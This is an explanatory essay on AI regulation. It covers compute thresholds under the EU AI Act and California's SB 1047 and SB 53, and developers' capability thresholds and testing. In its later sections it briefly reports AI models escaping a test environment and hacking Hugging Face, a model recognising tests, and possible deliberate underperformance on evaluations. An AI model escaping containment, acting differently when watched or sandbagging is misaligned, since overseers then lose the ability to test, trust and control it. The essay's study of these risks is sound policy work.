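Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024. They start from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes in predicting text. More compute reliably lowers the error, a lower error tends to mean more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to mean more risk. They accept that every link is imperfect. As an invented example, if each link were linear with a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

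Compute is a weak basis for deciding what a company must do, but the alternatives are hard to use before a model is trained. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, or count its users. A company planning a large training run knows roughly how much compute it will use because it has to book the chips. It can therefore strengthen its security before training begins, whereas a rule based on test results would come too late to stop somebody stealing the model. A cloud provider can use its own records to check how much compute was used, without seeing the company's data or design.

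Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. In early 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 40 per cent of full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million with 50 per cent added for failures. With the same allowance, reaching 10^25 would cost $10.4 million. SB 1047's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were therefore nearly equivalent when legislators debated them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of reaching 10^25 higher, at tens of millions of euros. Clark thought many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and predicted that the EU would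 have to regulate more companies than it expected.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. They can use it to decide which companies must notify them and test their models, and should then use the test results to decide which safeguards those companies need. Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. The first two rules did the opposite. The EU asked more of companies than the US executive order did, but set its threshold ten times lower. Companies' right to contest the EU's presumption partly offsets this, and Heim and Koessler thought that codes of practice could match the safeguards to the test results.

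### Early objections and replies

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, arguing that they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere trained its own models and so had an interest in the outcome, but her technical points do not depend on that.

Hooker mainly argued that compute does not determine capability, because better data, better designs and further training can all improve a model with little extra compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her argument for policymakers, notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But compute also depends on the amount of training text, and Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the six-operation formula, Llama used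 about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker, but much less strongly than the 22-fold difference in size suggests. Heim and Koessler reply that with any given set of methods, less compute still means a less capable model, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as methods improve.

Hooker also argued that a model's risk depends on who uses it and for what, not only on its capability. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, similarly told the Associated Press that widely used products could do harm without reaching California's threshold. Heim and Koessler agree, and would leave discrimination in hiring, breaches of privacy and similar harms to laws that apply regardless of a model's size. This answers the objection as long as those laws exist. The EU has them in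 the same Act as its threshold, but the American order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies.

Other critics expected companies to game the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik, a science-policy expert, warned in an article excerpted by CNAS (2023) that companies might seek similar performance while staying just below it. Heim and Koessler think this is hard, because a company that cuts compute with the same methods gets a worse model. But a company can also change its methods. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a company that trains a large model above 10^25 operations, never sells it in the EU, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that is nearly as good. The Act counts the computing used to generate artificial data, which may close part of this gap, and the Commission could designate the smaller model anyway. But the Commission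 would first have to notice how capable the model was, and the threshold was supposed to make that unnecessary. Users can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach.

Some opponents objected to regulating models at all. Google (2023) told European legislators that thresholds based on compute or user numbers were unsuitable, and wanted binding rules only for high-risk uses. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. Every rule in the table would still allow a company to train such a model. The cost of complying would matter more to a smaller firm, but the legal scholar Hacker (2023) cited a study that put it at roughly 1 per cent of development costs even for models trained with 10^24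 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

The way officials picked the numbers makes it harder to dismiss Hooker's complaint that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a measure of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that the evidence a rule needs depends on what the rule demands. If a company has to register a harmless model, it loses some time on paperwork, but the government learns what companies are building. A rule that stopped companies from releasing certain models would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits. By that standard, the evidence was good enough for the reporting duties in the American order and SB 53. The evidence for the EU's duty to reduce risks is weaker, unless regulators base the safeguards they demand on what each model can do.

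## Do compute thresholds still pick out the models they were meant to?

American and European officials based their compute thresholds on the size of the largest models of 2023. Companies have since trained models with much more compute, so more models cross a fixed threshold every year. They have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, so some very capable models stay below the threshold. A threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some of the most important ones.

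### How many models are above the line?

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites these estimates and forecasts the totals for the end of 2028.

| Threshold (operations) | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
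| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecasters expected the compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that companies would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, so more compute mostly means more very large models, and the number added rises each year.

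The EU will not regulate all of these models. Some will be available only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. The forecast could also be too low, because it relies on a database of notable models and leaves out companies that modify models built by others. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't test it.

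Covering too many models has more serious consequences now that the EU can enforce its rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission also has to find staff to supervise every model above the threshold, including many that are much less capable than the best.

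### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the first solid evidence of the opposite failure. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

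Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. He previously guessed that versions 4.5 to 4.8 of Claude Opus, the next model down, used 3 × 10^26. He now thinks they used less than 10^26, which would make his earlier guess at least three times too high. If a well-informed outsider can be that far off, a regulator without the company's records can't tell which side of the line a model is on. Lists of models above 10^26 may also include some that used less.

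### Why less compute buys more

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a sixth of that, about 1.7 × 10^25, next year and about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years.

The rate is very uncertain, and the choice of rate makes a large difference after a few years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and a different group, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or just under threefold a year. The range was 5 to 14 months, or roughly fivefold down to less than twofold a year. That paper measured how well models predict text, whereas the later estimate used scores on tests of ability, so the two need not agree.

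| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10^26 | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the sixfold estimate is right, by October 2026 a company could use less than a twentieth of the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2023.

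Whether this makes a threshold too high depends on its purpose. If regulators want to examine the most capable current models, and every company adopts the better methods, the models trained with the most compute are still the most capable, so the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. But if regulators want to examine any model that could help somebody attack a power grid, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves, because such a model is about as dangerous whether or not a better one exists. Politicians have wanted thresholds to serve both purposes, which is impossible with a single number.

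Companies also adopt new methods at different times, so ranking models by compute can be wrong too. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* puts its share of overall progress at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A threshold on the final training run ignores those experiments, so a company could use an enormous amount of compute to discover an efficient method and then train a model that falls below the line.

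Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between compute and capability. In this second stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and a program adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a different index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but that doesn't prove they caused it. California's threshold includes the compute used for reinforcement learning but counts every operation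 equally, however much it improves the model.

None of the thresholds counts the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations. A customer then has it attempt a hard programming problem a thousand times and keeps whichever program passes the tests. The customer gets much better results than somebody who asks once, but the model's training compute is still 9 × 10^25 operations. The gain is greatest for work that a computer can check, which includes some kinds of hacking.

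The last cause is distillation, or training one model on a stronger one's outputs, as in Harned's example. The EU's rule on artificial training data may partly cover it, but California's definition does not mention such data. Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a Mythos model. A company that distils its own model has usually already crossed the threshold with the larger one, but another company could buy access to that larger model and train on its answers without crossing the threshold itself.

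These changes also affect proposals for international agreements. The post that began the LessWrong discussion raises concerns about a plan that relies on inspectors monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. If efficiency then rose sixfold in a year, it would take only 1.7 × 10^25.

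### What Anthropic's figure means under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a single model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is probably one, since Kaplan said only that most of its models fell below that figure. But nearly all of a developer's duties under the Act concern its frontier models, which the Act defines by the same threshold.

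| Duty | Does it extend to a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (large developers) | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | No |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No, although the Act encourages it |
| Protect whistleblowers | Only if they report catastrophic risks, which the Act ties to frontier models, or breaches of the Act |

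If Kaplan's figures are right, California therefore does not require Anthropic to publish a safety report for most of the models it released in 2026. Anthropic can still publish reports voluntarily, but the legislature passed SB 53 partly because voluntary reporting was inconsistent. A competitor that reached the same capabilities without exceeding 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under SB 53.

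The Act states that legislation needs to "track the frontier". It also states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. It has no provision for a model at the frontier but below the threshold.

Lowering the compute threshold would not close every gap in the Act. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident and that it did so voluntarily. Most of the Act's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so a lower threshold would probably have made no difference. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that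 could breach another organisation's security.

### Has anyone gamed the threshold?

There is no clear public evidence that a company has trained a smaller model to avoid a compute threshold. The Claude figures don't clearly show avoidance, because Anthropic said that in many cases it had used "considerably less" than 10^26, and a company that wanted the best possible model without the regulatory requirements would train right up to the threshold. Anthropic also has little to gain from staying below it, because SB 53 mostly requires the company to publish information. According to the investor David Sacks, Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

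The lack of evidence of gaming isn't very reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to find any. They would have to look for training runs bunched just below a threshold, but companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three can't distinguish 0.9 × 10^26 from 1.1 × 10^26.

The way operations are counted is easier to game. SB 53 includes in a model's total the operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each adding 1.5 × 10^25. The third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. If the company treated that update as a new model and counted only the latest work, it would report 1.5 × 10^25. The Act's wording is against that reading, but somebody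 still has to decide whether a model descends from an earlier one. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining existing models, so the question is likely to come up.

Chips can also work with shorter numbers, which lets them do more operations a second. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so using shorter numbers does not get a company under the threshold, but it does make the total harder to check. By Nesov's figures, an inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, could get the total wrong by a factor of two on older Nvidia chips and more than four on the newest.

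Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit all the computing a company spends on making its models more capable, so they need a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They would exclude some safety research and product development so that this work could continue under the limit. But companies could relabel other work to fit each exclusion, so in doubtful cases Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The same reasoning favours counting all the training behind a series of models, and any computing used to generate their training data.

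### Revising the European threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission judges when an update is necessary. It can make the change through a delegated act, which amends a detail of a law without reopening the whole of it. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments block it.

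MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the European Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025, including one on training-compute thresholds. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi wrote that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. No amendment was apparent by early December.

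Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for caution about raising the European threshold, which people who call it outdated usually consider too low. If the Commission moved it to 10^26, the Act would no longer presume that most of the Claude models released in 2026 pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate them individually, but it would need the criteria it has been neglecting.

Americans are having the same argument about Anthropic's draft. In October 2026 Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold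 Could Raise Costs* (2026). The forecast of 165 models by 2028 supports his concern about smaller companies. But four days later Kaplan showed that a threshold anywhere near 10^27 would miss most of the models of an acknowledged frontier company.

### California's yearly review

In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that its definitions would become outdated. The Act requires the state's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this review as a response to "scope creep", the risk that growing compute would bring more and more developers under the Act. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14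 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of such reports, listed none as filed.

The department can only advise. California's vetoed *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition itself each year. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Keeping the decision with elected legislators makes it harder for companies to lobby quietly for a higher number, but an outdated threshold then lasts until the legislature passes a bill.

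The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also tells the California Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer find out before training whether the law applies. These are the advantages of a bright line, and they favour compute over tests of capability. But compute is harder for outsiders to verify than legislators may have assumed, since the public compute estimates for Claude were wrong.

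A larger revision may come sooner. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown powers and the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). If the baseline standards applied to every company, the compute threshold would matter less for those standards. But if legislators kept the 10^26 definition for the shutdown powers, the state might be unable to use them on some of the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53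 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and treats the question of which companies such laws should cover as still open.

### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

Regulators could avoid constant amendments by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tests a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Its median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 per cent range runs from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that much more easily than around a total that grows faster every year.

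This fixes over-inclusion but could make under-inclusion worse. If the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure suggests, the line would be at 10^26 and most of the 2026 Claude models would again fall below it. One company's enormous run could also immediately exempt its competitors from their duties, even though their models would be no less dangerous.

Developers would find a moving line harder to follow, too. A company planning a training run does not know how much compute its rivals have used, and those rivals have commercial reasons to keep that secret. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce a new threshold each January. Companies would then have a fixed number for the year, but the regulator would also need reports from developers below the line to be sure it had found the largest run.

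### Thresholds based on the company

A trigger can also depend on the developer's size. The California Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to spare smaller startups, and later raised it to $500 million. A company must also meet the compute threshold, so the revenue test cannot bring in companies that fall below that threshold.

A company test used on its own would deal with several of the problems above. A developer can't reduce its revenue by finding a more efficient algorithm, and accountants already audit revenue figures. The duties could cover all of a large AI developer's most capable models, including those below 10^26. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A retailer with a small AI team could easily exceed $500 million, while a laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would have no revenue.

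The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, tries to cover such cases by listing several measures of size. A company could qualify with a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in either AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 AI employees, or a training run above 10^26 operations. A commission could adjust the compute figure. The draft also includes a requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems, which should exclude the retailer. A company would find it hard to stay below every threshold, but the definitions of an AI employee and AI revenue would be open to legal dispute.

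Spending on one model is a narrower measure, and a threshold based on it stops covering training runs of a given size as computing gets cheaper. Besides its $100 million test, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* set a $10 million threshold for adapting an existing model, and it raised both amounts with inflation. If computing fell to half the price Clark assumed in 2024, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million, well below the $100 million threshold, which would itself be rising with inflation.

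Kaplan's figures and the forecast together support combining a low compute threshold with a test of company size. A line at 10^25 would probably still cover most leading models, and a test based on revenue or total AI spending would exempt the startups Sacks worries about. That test would also exempt a small company that distilled a dangerous model from somebody else's, so regulators would still need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

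## How do AI developers set, test and rewrite capability thresholds?

Training compute is a loose guide to what a model can do, so the largest AI developers also test their models for specific dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer has committed to add stronger safeguards or to stop. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless the company can block requests for that help. It publishes this commitment in advance, tests each new model for the ability, and adds the safeguards if a model has it.

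Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but laws such as California's SB 53 now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document in May to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

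### The current thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each danger. It says a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one at the Critical level could open up new ones.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI |
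|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Higher: can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High and Critical, as defined above |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Critical: can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal |
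| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation | High and Critical, as defined above |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if it lacked extra safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary of the first edition, lists levels for biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and machine-learning research.

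A model that is very good at hacking could therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic. Anthropic limits its policy to the most extreme catastrophes and deals with other dangers elsewhere, including in its rules for users.

Most of these thresholds work as standards that require judgment, though they look like bright lines. Two experts could agree about everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it "significantly" helps a novice, or whether the systems it broke into were "hardened".

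### How the tests work

Testers cannot ethically have people build weapons with a model, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of this kind in OpenAI's November 2026 report on its newest models. In the first, a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, so the model could not have learned the answers online. In the second, the model invents a computational method, such as one that predicts a protein's stability, and testers grade the method's accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

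Outside testers also need to know what a model can do if somebody gets past its safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested one version of OpenAI's model with its biological safeguards removed and others with all of them in place. It found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, but an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

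### Why a low score can mislead

A model's score depends on how long testers let it work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models increasingly large token budgets for the same tasks. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

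AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a company had set a threshold at 8 hours, the same model would cross it only with the larger budget.

The right computing budget for a test is the one an attacker could afford, which is hard to know and rises as tokens get cheaper. A model could therefore cross a threshold after its release even if nobody alters it. Extra computing does not always help, though. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

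Test results depend on technique as well as computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's report, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Mowshowitz also worried that models might deliberately underperform, which would make a small drop in some of Astra's biology scores hard to interpret. Giving a model more time does not solve this problem, because it can still hold back.

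### Why a high score can mislead

A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical help than a written test, because it measured what people managed to do.

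The models may still have helped. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of 76 novices finished the tasks without AI and 8 of 77 finished with it. The success rate would have roughly doubled, but chance alone often produces a gap that small, so the result would not be statistically significant. A trial of this size can rule out a very large effect more easily than a moderate one. The trial also covered only novices and older models, and the companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

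Testers therefore have to choose between quick tests that may not predict how much a model would really help people and slow trials that measure how much last year's models helped. Larger trials would reduce statistical uncertainty but would probably take even longer.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Before 2026, Anthropic required a model that crossed the lower threshold to have safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, a name modelled on laboratories' biosafety levels. The company's plans from October 2024 had four layers: controls on who could use a model, software that checked requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the safeguards.

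Anthropic activated these safeguards for some models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says it also adds them as a precaution when it cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold. Since passing the threshold only triggers safeguards, a mistake in this direction does relatively little harm. The model may refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, although Anthropic can exempt trusted users.

By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were ambiguous too. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence that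 a model might have crossed one is much less persuasive. In September, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. When Anthropic added it in March 2025, a model crossed it if it could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026, and a model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and defines "otherwise" as with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the comparison at 2023 is sensible, because if Anthropic compared each model with the one before, it might never find a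 large enough difference. But testing directly whether a model crosses the threshold would require hiring such a team and having it develop a weapon.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in a separate review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

That judgement matters less than the wording of the threshold suggests. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to warn policymakers about specific threats. It recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including security that would probably keep out well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to them on its own.

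### How Anthropic's policy has changed

| Version | Added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Safety levels; a commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready | |
| October 2024 | A threshold for AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; a fixed margin between tested models and the threshold; automatic safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own |
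| March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; a second one for AI research | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Public safety goals; risk reports every three to six months; outside review in some cases | The commitment to hold back whatever rivals do |
| April to July 2026 | More power for a supervisory trust to ask for outside review; clearer thresholds | Unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) |

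Many of the early changes replaced numbers with judgement. In 2024 Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise safety margin, and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by doubling the time allowed between rounds. It said rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, but the change also allowed full checks to be less frequent.

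The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement in the same month it first applied the safeguards. It argued that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders have grounds for suspicion when a company relaxes a requirement just as it takes effect, and they could not easily check how many employees could have stolen the model.

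Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version included a promise to pause if the company could not put such safeguards in place. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

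Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its test results were too uncertain to make a strong public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it could not meet some of the highest standards without help. The research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It could have kept the old promise by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

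The argument about rivals is serious, but it also applied in 2023. The difference was that Anthropic no longer expected governments to step in by the time its models became dangerous enough. Its original promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when it was hard to keep. The company dropped it before that point, so its next promise will be less credible. In return, outsiders get regular risk reports, which earlier versions of the policy did not require, and they may learn more from these than from a promise.

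The threshold for automated AI research has been especially unstable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its 2025 policy, which had a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy requires a model to replace the whole research staff or double the pace of progress. A new category, for AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, covers some of the gap between the old and new thresholds.

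Anthropic has since clarified the doubling test twice. If AI developers would normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing each year, progress has doubled when they achieve an 81-fold increase, or two years' normal progress, in one year. The July version adds that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could do a very large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

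Schuett and colleagues advised moving from principles to rules over time, but Anthropic's policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The policy now calls for a convincing argument that a model is safe, because the company found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

### OpenAI's thresholds and the first Critical model

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. In April 2025 the company dropped the bottom two, which no longer distinguished between its models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model rated above medium risk, but would now release a high-risk one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also dropped its separate threshold for persuasion and addressed it instead in the rules on how people may use its products. At the same time, it began studying possible new risk categories,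 including models deliberately underperforming.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it was vague about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The critic also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

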